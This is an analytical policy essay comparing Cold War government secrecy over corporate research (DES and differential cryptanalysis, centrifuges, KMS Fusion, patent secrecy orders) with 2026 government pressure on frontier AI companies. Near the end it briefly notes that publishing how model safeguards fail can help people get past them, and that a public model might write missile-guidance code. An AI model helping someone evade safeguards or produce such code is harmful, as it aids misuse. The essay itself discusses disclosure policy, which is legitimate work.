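Military demand may encourage openness in one area, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Nvidia and Reflection, two of the suppliers in the May 2026 agreements, make or plan to make them. Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026) reports that Michael has described such models as a priority and wants an "American alternative" to China's. Open-weight models would also spare the department another dispute like the one with Anthropic.

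So far, this is weak evidence that defence work makes companies more open. Nvidia was publishing its Nemotron models before the agreement, and it has a commercial reason to, since people who run free models need chips. Reflection had planned to release open models anyway. A Pentagon contract could help pay for more of them, but the military's modified versions and the tasks it uses them for would remain secret.

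The government's review of new models could also hinder open releases. Protect Democracy describes the framework as covering models whose developers do not release their code. In August, The Daily Signal reported that the administration was considering extending it to open models. Officials would have a stronger reason to delay open models, because a company can restrict access to ChatGPT after release but can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

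## Secrecy in Cold War corporate laboratories

During the Cold War, Bell Labs (the research arm of the telephone company AT&T), IBM, RCA and General Electric all published important science while working on secret military contracts. Most of the secrecy came with the contracts, but the government sometimes also restricted research that companies had begun for their own reasons, including IBM's work on encryption, several companies' work on enriching uranium, and the fusion experiments of KMS, a small firm in Michigan.

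### Public research and secret contracts

Bell Labs could afford research with no obvious military or commercial use because its parent, AT&T, was a telephone monopoly. Most of the local Bell companies paid for research through a levy on their service revenues. State regulators approved the levy, which supported almost six decades of work, according to the National Academies' *Renewing U.S. Telecommunications Research* (2006). IEEE Spectrum's *The End of AT&T* puts AT&T's 1974 revenues at $26 billion, or 1.4% of US gross domestic product.

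IBM, RCA and General Electric had no such levy, and military money dominated federal research. War on the Rocks reports that defence made up about 85% of federal research and development spending in the Sputnik era, compared with roughly 49% today. The Pentagon provided a smaller share of federal basic research funding, $72 million of $162 million (44%) in 1952, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980). By 1980 its share was below 10%.

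The economist Kenneth Flamm found that between 1949 and 1959 the government paid for an average of 59% of computer research at a group of large firms including IBM, General Electric, RCA and the Bell System. The historian Thomas Misa found that by 1953 the military was paying for about half of Bell Labs' transistor research. Both figures cover fields that interested the military, so they probably overstate its share of the laboratories' total budgets.

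The companies did much of their classified work at separate sites. Bell Labs developed missile systems at Whippany, New Jersey, while many of its best-known physicists worked at Murray Hill. General Electric ran a separate laboratory for naval reactors, and AT&T's manufacturing arm managed the Sandia weapons laboratory from 1949. A physicist in open research could therefore work without a clearance and discuss results with visitors.

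Researchers' freedom to publish depended largely on who funded their work. Those on company projects could usually publish once the company had protected any patents. Those on secret contracts needed the government's approval to publish, and many had to pass loyalty screening. The Supreme Court restricted this screening in 1959 because the Pentagon had not let an engineer confront his accusers.

Bell Labs showed the transistor to military officials before announcing it in 1948, in case they wanted to classify it, but they did not. Claude Shannon, a Bell Labs mathematician, wrote a classified report on cryptography in 1945 and could not publish a version until 1949.

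Scientists and executives had helped create this system themselves. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* describes how physicists in the United States began withholding papers on nuclear fission in 1940, before the country entered the war. One unpublished result showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists wrongly concluded from their own measurements that it would not, and turned to heavy water, but they never obtained enough of it.

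That same year, a government committee of leading scientists and officials, including Bell Labs president Frank Jewett, adopted the rule that people should receive only the secrets they needed for their own task. The committee wanted to convince the armed forces that civilian researchers could keep secrets. Quist suggests that this wartime experience made scientists more willing to accept controls in peacetime.

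### IBM and differential cryptanalysis

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM to encrypt the messages between its cash machines and its central computer. Without encryption, a thief could record the message that authorised a payment, send it again and empty the machine. IBM formed a team at two sites in New York state. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, gave the team technical advice. In 1977 the National Bureau of Standards adopted the team's cipher as the Data Encryption Standard, or DES.

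The government published the whole DES cipher but not the reasons for its design, and many people suspected that the designers had hidden a weakness in it. Coppersmith, who had worked on the design, wrote in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that by 1974 the team knew of a powerful attack, now called differential cryptanalysis, and had strengthened DES against it. He explained that the design criteria were kept secret because anyone who read them could have worked out the attack.

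DES encrypts text in 64-bit blocks with a secret 56-bit key. In each of 16 rounds, it combines bits of the text with bits of the key, then looks up the result in tables called S-boxes, which replace each group of six bits with four. Someone who knows the text but not the key can soon no longer work out the intermediate values.

In differential cryptanalysis, the attacker gets the machine to encrypt two texts that differ in a chosen way, and follows the difference between them instead of the texts themselves. DES combines text and key with an operation called exclusive or, written ⊕, which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. For text bits a and b and a key bit k:

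(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

The key cancels out, so the attacker knows the difference that enters an S-box without knowing the key. S-boxes also produce some output differences more often than others. In an example from Coppersmith, one input difference can produce only eight of the 16 possible output differences, and one of those eight occurs for eight of the 32 possible pairs of inputs. An attacker can use these patterns to predict how a difference will pass through the rounds. A pair of encrypted texts that fits the prediction reveals something about the key.

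The IBM team could not remove these regularities, but it limited them. For any nonzero input difference, no output difference could occur for more than eight of the 32 pairs, or one in four. The team also arranged the connections between rounds so that differences would spread to many S-boxes. If a prediction has to hold at 19 S-boxes that behave independently, its chance of success is at most (1/4)¹⁹, or about one in 275 billion.

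The best differential attack on the full cipher therefore needs the target machine to encrypt about 160 trillion texts chosen by the attacker, which Coppersmith considers infeasible in practice. His account answers the suspicion about the S-boxes well, because outsiders could check the tables against his published criteria, but it does not address the separate complaint that a 56-bit key was too short.

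Researchers outside IBM found the method gradually. Bert den Boer used some of its ideas in 1988 against FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT. Adi Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened DES in 1989 without revealing how it worked, and Sean Murphy published the method in 1990. Papers by Eli Biham and Shamir soon followed. Biham and Shamir noted in their later book, *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, that Coppersmith had told them of IBM's earlier discovery shortly before the book went to press.

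The method stayed out of the open literature for about 16 years after IBM knew it. Coppersmith writes that the decision to withhold it came after discussions with the NSA, but he does not say who made it. An encyclopedia article hosted by SolarSPELL cites the journalist Steven Levy for the stronger claim that the NSA asked IBM to keep the method secret. The two accounts are compatible, and neither mentions a legal order. IBM therefore seems to have agreed voluntarily, although it had good reasons to agree because it sold computers to the government.

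The secrecy did little harm to IBM, whose own cipher was already protected, but it did more to other designers. NTT's engineers built a cipher that was weak against a method IBM had known for years, and anyone who relied on such a cipher was exposed to the NSA and to any other service that had found the method. This was the purpose of the secrecy, which Coppersmith attributes to concern about losing an American advantage in cryptography.

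### Private gas-centrifuge research

IBM could choose what to publish, whereas the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) claimed legal control over the results of companies that worked on enriching uranium.

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the slightly heavier atoms move outwards, leaving gas nearer the centre richer in uranium-235, which can fuel reactors and bombs. In 1960 several American companies wanted to develop the technology, partly because private firms in Western Europe had improved it. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) summarises the Atomic Energy Commission's warning that it would not be too difficult to build a secret plant for highly enriched uranium. Officials worried that countries such as China might acquire centrifuges.

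Richard Hewlett, the Energy Department's chief historian, traced what followed in a study for the House Committee on Government Operations. The commission did not want to put American firms at a disadvantage, so at first it offered to let them see the government's secret centrifuge research if they accepted the commission's security rules, shared their technical data and licensed their inventions to the government for a royalty.

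Staff then noticed that a company could avoid these terms by not asking for the commission's secret data, so on 20 April 1961 the commission extended them to companies that did not want the data. This implied that private centrifuge research would produce Restricted Data, which is secret from the moment it exists, though the commission avoided saying so clearly.

By 1964 the commission's contractors were well ahead of the private companies, and its staff proposed ending the companies' access to government research. A new regulation would still let the companies continue their own work under stricter controls. It would also state openly that the commission could control nuclear information that a private person produced without government help.

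That claim led to a long legal argument. The law's definition of Restricted Data made no exception for private work. But in 1965 Wayne Barrett, a Justice Department lawyer, doubted that Congress had meant to take such a drastic step without mentioning it. He also noted that several of the law's security provisions concerned contractors and licence holders. Franklin Parks, a lawyer at the commission, replied that Congress had written the law in 1946, when the public was preoccupied with protecting the secret of the bomb.

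Parks had the better argument about the definition, but Barrett had the better one about enforcement. Mary Cheh, a law professor whose article the committee reprinted, later concluded that the commission could impose its security rules only on its own staff, licence holders and contractors. The Justice Department eventually accepted the regulation on condition that it did not mention criminal penalties.

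When the commission published the proposal in 1967, the New York City Bar Association and the American Civil Liberties Union objected that it violated freedom of speech. Industry's concerns were mostly practical. Companies worried about handing over commercial secrets, because the commission had not always kept such information from their competitors. In January 1969 the commissioners were still unconvinced and sent the legal questions out for further study, and they never issued the regulation.

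In the mid-to-late 1960s, the Atomic Energy Commission asked four firms with access permits to discontinue their centrifuge research, and all four complied, Quist reports. The commission had made a similar request in 1950, asking *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb. The magazine deleted several sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed.

The commission made a request to avoid a court case it might have lost. The request was also difficult to refuse, because the commission controlled the permits and the government's own centrifuge research. Its fear that the technology would spread was reasonable, since a small enrichment plant was easier to hide. But the commission was also deciding whether private firms could continue in a field where they competed with its own contractors.

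### KMS Fusion

The same conflict of interest arose over laser fusion, in which a powerful laser hits a tiny shell of hydrogen fuel from all sides. The outer surface blows off and drives the rest inwards. If the pressure and temperature rise high enough, the atoms fuse and release energy. A hydrogen bomb also compresses its fuel, using radiation from a fission bomb instead of a laser, so research on laser fusion as a power source could reveal something about weapons.

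Keith Brueckner, a physicist at the University of California, San Diego, became interested in the idea after the commission sent him to a conference in the Soviet Union in 1968. He then used government money to run computer calculations. Scienceline reports that the commission was not interested and the Pentagon paid, but Brueckner later remembered a grant from the commission. His results suggested that a laser could compress the fuel as well as heat it. He took the idea to Keeve Siegel, the head of KMS Industries, who agreed to finance a laboratory.

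Brueckner told Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, that the commission informed him in 1969 that the work was classified and must stop (*Interview of Keith Brueckner*, 2008). He and Siegel then met its leaders, who let them continue after a delay of a few months. Brueckner remembered the commission as strict but fair, but Wellerstein notes that letters from the time give a less friendly impression. The letters are probably better evidence than a memory almost 40 years old.

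The commission had no regulation for such a case because it had just shelved its draft. It therefore used a no-cost contract, under which the government paid nothing and KMS accepted the commission's secrecy rules. The contract gave the commission a clear legal basis, and KMS got permission to continue.

Government officials took a broader view of their powers. In a paper on laser fusion, the Atomic Energy Commission (1970) stated that its guidance on Restricted Data applied to all US citizens, not only to people on government projects. Officials were less sure what should be secret. Michael May of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory reported wide disagreement about this in a May 1971 letter, which the Atomic Energy Commission (1971) circulated.

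KMS Fusion, formed in 1971 to research laser fusion, produced the first neutrons from the process in the United States on 1 May 1974, which showed that some of the fuel had fused. Private investors had paid for all the company's work until then, according to *The Participation of KMS Fusion, Inc* (Staats, 1978), a report by the head of Congress's audit office. Federal contracts began in February 1975 and totaled about $22 million by February 1978.

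Secrecy affected the company but did not stop the project. Brueckner's papers suggest that everyone on the project had to be a US citizen who had never worked on military lasers. In 1972 scientists at Livermore published an important article on compressing fuel with lasers. Brueckner, who had not been free to publish the same ideas, received no warning and was upset. The government laboratories, KMS's main competitors, were better placed to get their own work declassified.

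The record of one patent shows how long the restrictions could last:

| Date | Brueckner's application for fusion fuel pellets |
|---|---|
| 13 July 1970 | He files the application |
| 16 October 1970 | The Patent Office imposes a secrecy order |
| 9 October 1974 | The Patent Office lifts the order |
| 26 June 1980 | A court overturns the Patent Office's refusal of a patent |
| 27 October 1981 | The Patent Office grants the patent |

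The secrecy order accounts for four of the 11 years. The Patent Office had also refused the application because the law bars patents on inventions useful only in atomic weapons. The court found that the pellets had other uses, and the Energy Department supported Brueckner.

The KMS case involved government control over ideas that were only partly private. Brueckner had started with public money and had learned how hydrogen bombs work as a consultant to Los Alamos in 1953. A Los Alamos scientist accused him of stealing the idea. Brueckner denied this but accepted that his knowledge of the bomb had influenced his designs. The commission had good reason to examine the work, and a researcher without that background would have had a stronger complaint.

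KMS failed to build a reactor more because its computer models were too simple than because secrecy delayed its work by a few months. Brueckner's team had expected to ignite the fuel with about a kilojoule of laser energy, and he later said this estimate was off by a factor of a thousand.

The commission kept looking for similar work elsewhere. In a 1972 public notice described by Secrecy News, it instructed "any person" who had demonstrated a way of separating isotopes to report it and receive instructions on classification.

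### The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951

The secrecy order on Brueckner's application was issued under a law that covered every kind of technology. In 1917, Congress first allowed the government to keep patent applications secret, but only in wartime. It widened the power in 1940, shortly before the United States entered the Second World War, and made it permanent in the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951.

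The act limited orders to one year, but those in force during a national emergency lasted until six months after the emergency ended. President Truman had declared an emergency in December 1950 over the Korean War, and it stayed in effect for decades. As a result, the government did not have to begin yearly reviews of the orders until March 1979.

| Date | Secrecy orders in force |
|---|---|
| Mid-1951 | 3,435 |
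| End of 1958 | 6,149 |
| 1959 to 1978 | between 4,100 and 5,100 |
| 1980 | about 3,500 |

These figures come from the House Committee on Government Operations, which investigated the system in 1980. By then, the military's patent board had requested more than 41,000 orders in 40 years, and no court had reviewed whether one was appropriate. An inventor who deliberately broke an order risked two years in prison.

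The act distinguished between inventions in which the government had a property interest, usually because it had paid for the work, and all others. Most orders covered inventions of the first kind, but some covered privately owned applications, including 76 orders that the Energy Department was maintaining in 1980. The military board called inventors outside the defence world "John Does", and the committee concluded that the system was heavily weighted against them.

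An established contractor could still sell a secret invention to the government, which was often the main customer. Conductron, a Michigan company, made radar-absorbing tiles for the F-111 aircraft under a secrecy order from 1963. It could supply the Air Force but couldn't tell most engineers that the material existed, even though it saw commercial uses for the tiles in antenna design. The Air Force declassified the tiles in September 1970, but the order on the patent application stayed in force until February 1975, apparently for no security reason.

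Few inventors claimed compensation. The Pentagon had received 29 claims since 1945, roughly one for every thousand secrecy orders, and had rejected ten. Large companies did best. International Telephone and Telegraph received $1 million in 1961, plus licence payments, for a radar invention that had been under an order during the Second World War. General Electric settled a similar case in 1977 for $400,000, plus $875,000 for a licence, after waiting more than 30 years from the end of the order, which few individual inventors could have done.

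### The 1985 directive on fundamental research

Universities generally tried to keep secret work away from their students. After World War II, they continued to manage some classified laboratories, such as Los Alamos, but mostly put them off campus, according to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982). In the early 1980s, US officials worried that the Soviet Union was learning too much from open American research and tried to use export rules to restrict some conference papers and foreign visitors.

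President Reagan settled much of this dispute in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), issued in September 1985. Under it, the results of fundamental research were to remain unrestricted as far as possible. If national security required control, agencies were to classify the research. They could not add their own restrictions to unclassified research, although those that Congress had written into law still applied.

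The directive covered federally funded basic and applied research at universities, colleges and laboratories, if scientists in the field would ordinarily publish and share the results. It explicitly distinguished this work from proprietary research and from industrial development, design and production. It could therefore cover publishable science that a company laboratory did with federal money, but not a product the company developed with its own money.

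The directive would probably have changed none of the three cases. IBM was designing a commercial product and appears to have kept its method secret by agreement. The centrifuge companies and KMS were subject to claims under the Atomic Energy Act, which the directive left in place.

Corporate laboratories gained more from a related principle in the export rules, which came to treat a company's research as fundamental once its scientists could publish the results without restrictions meant to protect commercial secrets. The company's own publication policy therefore helped determine how much protection it had from the government.

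### Patents, military supply and recruitment

The government also pushed companies towards openness, most directly through antitrust law. The Justice Department sued AT&T in 1949 to separate it from its manufacturing arm, Western Electric. The Pentagon, which depended on Western Electric for military equipment, opposed a break-up. In the January 1956 settlement, AT&T kept Western Electric but had to license nearly 8,000 existing patents, free to most applicants, and later patents at reasonable rates. It also had to stay out of most businesses other than regulated communications and government work.

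The decree required AT&T to let others use what its patents already disclosed, but it did not require the company to publish anything. AT&T could no longer enter most of the industries that its inventions made possible, so it lost little by letting its scientists publish on those inventions. Its telephone monopoly protected the income that paid for the research. The decree did not affect classified work or inventions under secrecy orders.

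Transistor technology had begun to spread before the decree. The Pentagon wanted several suppliers for its electronics, because a single supplier could fail or charge too much, and those suppliers needed to know how to make the parts. In 1951 and 1952 Bell Labs taught its methods to military contractors and to companies that had bought licences. The military also wanted secrecy, but for a component it needed in large numbers, supply could matter more.

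Recruitment gave companies another reason to allow publication, since scientists build their reputations on published work. According to the National Academies, many scientists who had worked on secret wartime projects were eager to return to universities. A company that wanted to hire them had to offer some of the freedom they would have had there.

But secrecy did not always put technical people off. Many wrote to Brueckner asking to join KMS Fusion, although the work was classified and the business risky, and he turned a lot of them down. He told Wellerstein that the prospect of a small fusion reactor for a few million dollars excited them. Brueckner's own publishable research declined while he worked on the project.

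## How the pressures on AI companies compare with those of the Cold War

The main secrecy laws of the Cold War are still in force, but they now affect companies in a very different position. During that period, IBM, Bell Labs and General Electric did some of their research with government money and published much of the rest. Frontier AI companies seem to earn only a small part of their income from defence, and they were already keeping methods secret before they had military contracts.

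| Point of comparison | Cold War corporate laboratories | Frontier AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Military money | Government paid for 59% of computer research at a group of large firms, 1949 to 1959 | OpenAI's Pentagon ceiling averages about 0.2% of its revenue a year |
| Legal power over privately made knowledge | Restricted Data and secrecy orders, rarely tested in court | The same laws, plus an export order on two models that lasted up to 18 days |
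| Control of staff | Clearances and loyalty screening for secret contracts | Clearances for secret work; for up to 18 days, a licence requirement for foreign staff |
| Review before publication | Required for secret contracts | Required for some cleared staff, not for ordinary company research; officials see some models before release |
| Commercial secrecy | Scientists could usually publish once the company had protected its patents | Companies withhold designs, training methods and weights |
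| Means of punishment | Loss of contracts or of access to government research; prison for breaking a secrecy order | Loss of contracts, exclusion from contractors' Pentagon work, export orders |
| Public access to the result | Papers, licensed patents and products, but not the secret work | Use of most commercial models, but not their methods or the government versions |

### Money, exclusion and control of releases

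A Cold War laboratory that fell out with the Pentagon could lose much of its budget for a whole field, such as transistor research at Bell Labs. Some defence companies today are far more dependent on the government. Lockheed earns 92.5% of its revenue from government contracts, according to Dubach's *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors*. Dubach expects AI companies to become defence contractors faster than Lockheed did, which took about 50 years. So far OpenAI seems to be moving in the opposite direction, because its commercial sales have grown much faster than the maximum value of its Pentagon work.

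The government is therefore in a weak position as a customer. In the article by Nguyen and Horowitz, Nguyen describes AI as a technology that the United States "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from". But the Pentagon can tell its contractors to keep a company's products out of their work, as it did with Anthropic, and the company loses sales to many customers at once. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) similarly argues that the government is not simply one buyer among others in this market.

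Control of model releases can cost a company even more, because it affects commercial income. If a company with $50 billion in annual revenue had to withdraw its best model for 18 days and lost a tenth of its sales during that period, it would lose about $250 million, more than the ceiling of one of the 2025 prototype contracts.

The legal basis for this kind of control is doubtful. Just Security argues that mandatory clearance before release would require a statute, and that courts would quickly block an attempt without one. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog notes that the Trump administration itself withdrew the planned export category for model weights in May 2025. Complying may still be cheaper than suing, because a company that wins its case after a year has lost a year's sales of a model that is by then out of date.

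### Weights, techniques and outputs

IBM's secret about differential cryptanalysis was an idea that a competent reader could have used after seeing a short paper, so the main danger was publication. Outsiders eventually discovered it themselves. Nobody will independently arrive at the same billions of numbers that make up a model's weights, but theft is the main danger because a stolen copy works immediately.

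The weights are also the basis of a product the company sells. An agency could keep a radar patent secret for decades without stopping the inventor's other business, but it can't keep a company's best model completely secret without shutting down much of its business. This favours restricting who may use a model over complete secrecy.

Yet even ordinary use of a model may release sensitive information. A user in a restricted country might get a public model to write code for missile guidance without obtaining its weights, as Just Security explains. Export rules handle this poorly because they were designed for separate transfers of particular items. The Atomic Energy Act raises a similar problem, and Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?* examines how it might apply to a system that works out how to build a nuclear weapon. The government rarely uses its power to classify private nuclear information,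 and had last done so in 2001, according to Secrecy News' *Nuclear Secrecy* (2021).

Models also make it harder to follow the rule that people should receive only the secrets they need. A missile laboratory could give each engineer the plans for one component, but a model trained on all the plans might reveal any of them to any user. Harding, an expert quoted by Fortune (2026), calls this a "Catch-22" because a model with enough information to do its job also contains too much. A platform such as Maven can avoid part of the problem by keeping the secrets outside the model.

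AI companies' training methods are secrets more like IBM's. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that these methods could let others train powerful models with fewer resources, and suggests that companies probably protect them even less than they protect model weights. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not weights. If so, the government would have a stronger legal case for controlling weights than for stopping researchers from explaining how to train better models.

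### Foreign researchers and cleared staff

KMS Fusion could apparently staff a secret project with US citizens alone, which would be much harder for a frontier AI company. *Strengthening America's AI Workforce* (Institute for Progress, 2025) reports that most people in the United States with PhD-level AI skills were born abroad. Just Security cites a finding that 72% of AI researchers educated in China now work at US institutions.

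Foreign-born scientists were important to nuclear research too. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, was among those who persuaded colleagues to withhold results on fission. But many of today's AI researchers come from China, the country that worries US officials most. A strict citizenship rule meant to hold China back would keep out some potential spies, but it would also send talented people there.

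Security clearances divide staff in both periods, though the division probably does more harm in an AI company. Bell Labs could develop missiles at one site and do open physics research at another, and the two groups had little need to talk. An AI company may use the same model for the public and the military, so cleared staff may find flaws that their uncleared colleagues need to fix.

The June 2026 executive order extends this problem to ordinary releases, because researchers without a clearance may not know whether the model they are training will meet the classified threshold.

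### Secrets the companies already kept

Patents encouraged Cold War companies to publish, whereas today's companies rely more on trade secrecy. AI companies also keep whole models to themselves. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) cites an OpenAI model that had reached gold-medal level in a mathematics olympiad but would not be released for months.

Because AI companies already withhold research themselves, government secrecy keeps less from the public than it would have at Bell Labs, where scientists would otherwise have published. A break with the Pentagon would not by itself make an AI company open about its research.

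Officials now also often know less than the companies. During the Cold War, the Atomic Energy Commission could judge private centrifuge research because its own contractors were ahead. The America First Policy Institute argues that the best AI capabilities exist in undisclosed models that only company staff can use, and it wants companies to disclose such models to the government at any stage of development.

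### Requests and results that outsiders cannot check

In the 1960s, the Atomic Energy Commission asked four firms to stop their centrifuge work, and all four did. In 2026, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 when the White House asked. In both cases, officials controlled something the companies needed. The centrifuge firms needed permits and government research, and OpenAI needed the freedom to sell its model.

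But AI companies can resist more openly than the centrifuge firms could. OpenAI published its objection to the process on the day it complied, and Anthropic sued the government in two courts. The centrifuge firms could not yet sell their technology, so a public fight would have done them a lot of harm for an uncertain reward. Frontier AI companies have large incomes and millions of customers who notice when a model disappears.

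Outsiders had more to examine with DES than they have today, because the cipher itself was public despite the secrecy around it. They have no copy of Claude Gov or ChatGPT Mil to test. Secrecy can also hinder the people who build safeguards. *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry body, lists the sensitivity of nuclear information among the difficulties in this field, along with uncertainty about which safeguards companies should develop.

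### Which Cold War case fits best?

The Manhattan Project is the most popular comparison for AI development but one of the weakest. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* calls the two polar opposites because the government started and supervised the atomic project and understood the science. Takshashila Institution's *Sooner or Later, Anthropic is Likely to Fall in Line* (2026) extends the contrast to the whole Cold War, arguing that the state then produced innovations and passed them on to industry. That claim is too broad, since Bell Labs invented the transistor and IBM designed the DES encryption algorithm for a commercial customer.

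Telecommunications is a better match in some ways. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) groups telecommunications with nuclear weapons and space exploration as technologies in which, unlike AI, the state was closely involved from the start. But *The End of the Foundation Model Era* describes private companies that built the networks, then were regulated, and finally had to give the government access. The second account is closer to AT&T's history, though AT&T had a regulated monopoly and frontier AI companies compete fiercely.

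Private centrifuge research is the closest Cold War parallel to how the government applies pressure to AI companies. The Atomic Energy Commission wasn't sure that it had legal power over the companies' own results, so it attached conditions to its help and later made a request. Officials in 2026 had an export law of uncertain scope, a voluntary framework and contracts they could withhold.

The two cases differ in what the government wanted. The Atomic Energy Commission was willing to let private centrifuge research end because its own contractors could continue the work. The Trump administration wants AI companies to keep building better models and to let agencies use them. If it shuts down a company, it loses that company's models, and only a competitor with nearly as good a model can replace them. Each additional frontier supplier therefore makes a threat to shut down any one of them more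 credible.

The physical inputs also differ. Each export-controlled dual-use nuclear good has between six and 59 manufacturers, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), whereas many steps in making advanced AI chips depend on a single company. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that several proposals apply the logic of nuclear non-proliferation to these bottlenecks.

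If governments can control the chips, they have less reason to keep the research secret. Better algorithms weaken this argument because they reduce the number of chips a given model needs. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) doubt that export controls can stop frontier AI from spreading.

### The argument for closer ties

Supporters of closer ties first cite the risk of theft. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) uses RAND's five-level security scale. It estimates that AI companies could reach level 3, which protects against moderately sophisticated attackers, in about a year, and level 4, which protects against highly sophisticated ones, in two to three years. Level 5, which protects against states that spend billions, would take at least five years and active help from national security agencies.

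In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) considers it very likely that Chinese intelligence services are targeting American AI laboratories. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, warned in *Situational Awareness*, his 2024 essay series on advanced AI, that without better security, the laboratories in San Francisco and London would in effect be China's leading ones. He also recounted how some physicists wanted to hide their fission results from the Nazis, while Niels Bohr insisted that secrecy must never enter physics.

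AI companies need help against foreign intelligence services, but that need supports only security ties with the government. The National Security Agency could help a company protect its weights without the Pentagon using the model, and the company could still publish how it tests for dangerous behaviour. Secrecy also doesn't guarantee protection, since spies, most of them motivated by ideology, passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union despite the Manhattan Project's controls.

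The other argument is that a government has to understand AI to make sensible decisions about it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) proposes that companies show officials selected information about models they use only internally, perhaps in return for privileged access to government resources. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* goes further and proposes a partnership between the US, its allies and the main companies, modelled on the F-35 fighter programme, which it acknowledges is notorious for delays and cost overruns. Both plans would inform governments, but officials who share a project's goals may become less willing to question it.

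### Secrecy and arms races

Critics fear that secrecy will make competition with China more dangerous, and the Cold War "missile gap" is a useful precedent. In November 1957 the Gaither Report, a secret study for President Eisenhower, warned that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in missiles. By June 1961, US intelligence had observed only four Soviet intercontinental missiles, but it put this estimate in a document classified above Top Secret. The public heard in a speech that October, almost four years after the Gaither Report, that there was no gap.

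*AI Behind Closed Doors* draws nearly the opposite lesson for AI. It recommends giving the public little or only general information about internal models, partly to avoid encouraging a race. The two arguments are compatible because openness calms a race when the truth is less alarming than the rumours, as it was in 1961, but may speed one up when a company is hiding a large advance. Since outsiders can't tell which is the case, a fixed policy of silence will sometimes make a race worse. A government that sees the internal models could decide case by case, but it may have reasons to exaggerate.

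Another worry is democratic control. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) found that major AI companies had adopted national security language in their advice to the government, and argued that this turns ordinary policy choices into questions of survival and makes regulation very hard to defend. Events in 2026 only partly support this argument, because the Trump administration cited national security to impose controls, including the export order on Anthropic.

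But those controls came with little public debate. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes how decisions about access to models have quietly moved out of open politics. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* gives a hypothetical example of the danger, in which officials secretly give one political party early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the other. The center wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure and review by the courts. This would let the government act in an emergency with much less secrecy.

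### A protected area for safety research

The Reagan directive NSDD-189 is a possible model for keeping some AI research open. The Pentagon reaffirmed it in 2010, according to the National Academies' *Confucius Institutes at U.S. Institutions of Higher Education* (2023). Stanford tells its researchers that the directive is meant to keep fundamental research free of deemed export restrictions, but that a project no longer counts as fundamental research if it accepts limits on publication or on foreign participants. The directive does not cover proprietary research, so much of the safety work at frontier companies would not qualify.

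There seems to be no detailed proposal to extend the directive to AI safety research in companies, but the case for doing so is fairly simple. A flaw in one model often exists in others, so publishing the finding lets several companies fix it. Much of the work also depends on foreign researchers, whom a secret programme would exclude.

The main difficulty is that safety research can itself be dangerous, because a paper on how a model's safeguards fail may help someone get past them. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes degrees of disclosure. Where full publication is too risky, researchers could share weights, prompts or test records with vetted outsiders who would repeat the work. If even that is too risky, they would publicly register that they are withholding something and why, and release it when the danger has passed. The strictest requirements would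 apply to claims that affect decisions about releasing or governing a model.

Public registration would be an improvement on the Cold War. For years, outsiders didn't know that IBM was withholding a method of attack. A register could have shown them that something was being withheld without describing it, although in cryptography even that hint might have helped rivals.

Other researchers want more control. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a system in which high-risk organisations would submit results to an authority before publishing, and cites the Atomic Energy Act and the Invention Secrecy Act as precedents. Such a system would have to survive a First Amendment challenge. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat classification of AI research as a prior restraint, which the government can justify only by showing "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage.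 The judge in the 1979 hydrogen bomb case accepted that the government had shown this and temporarily blocked the article, but the government had direct evidence of what such a bomb could do. Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that no comparable demonstration existed for AI.

EFF argues that free-speech protection should also cover access to the models themselves. It compares limits on models to the export controls on encryption software that it fought in the 1990s. The comparison is stronger for research papers than for a running model, because a running model can carry out an attack as well as describe one.

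Any protected area also needs a careful definition. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) warns that researchers in Europe may lose their exemption from the AI Act by publishing the model they studied. A US rule should therefore protect the release of results as well as the work that produced them.

Even a well-designed rule of this kind would restrain only the government. It could stop an agency from blocking a paper without classifying it, but it would not make OpenAI or Google publish a training method. Contract terms could do a little more. For example, the Pentagon could let a supplier publish a flaw found during military work that also affects its public model, once the supplier has repaired both versions and removed operational details.
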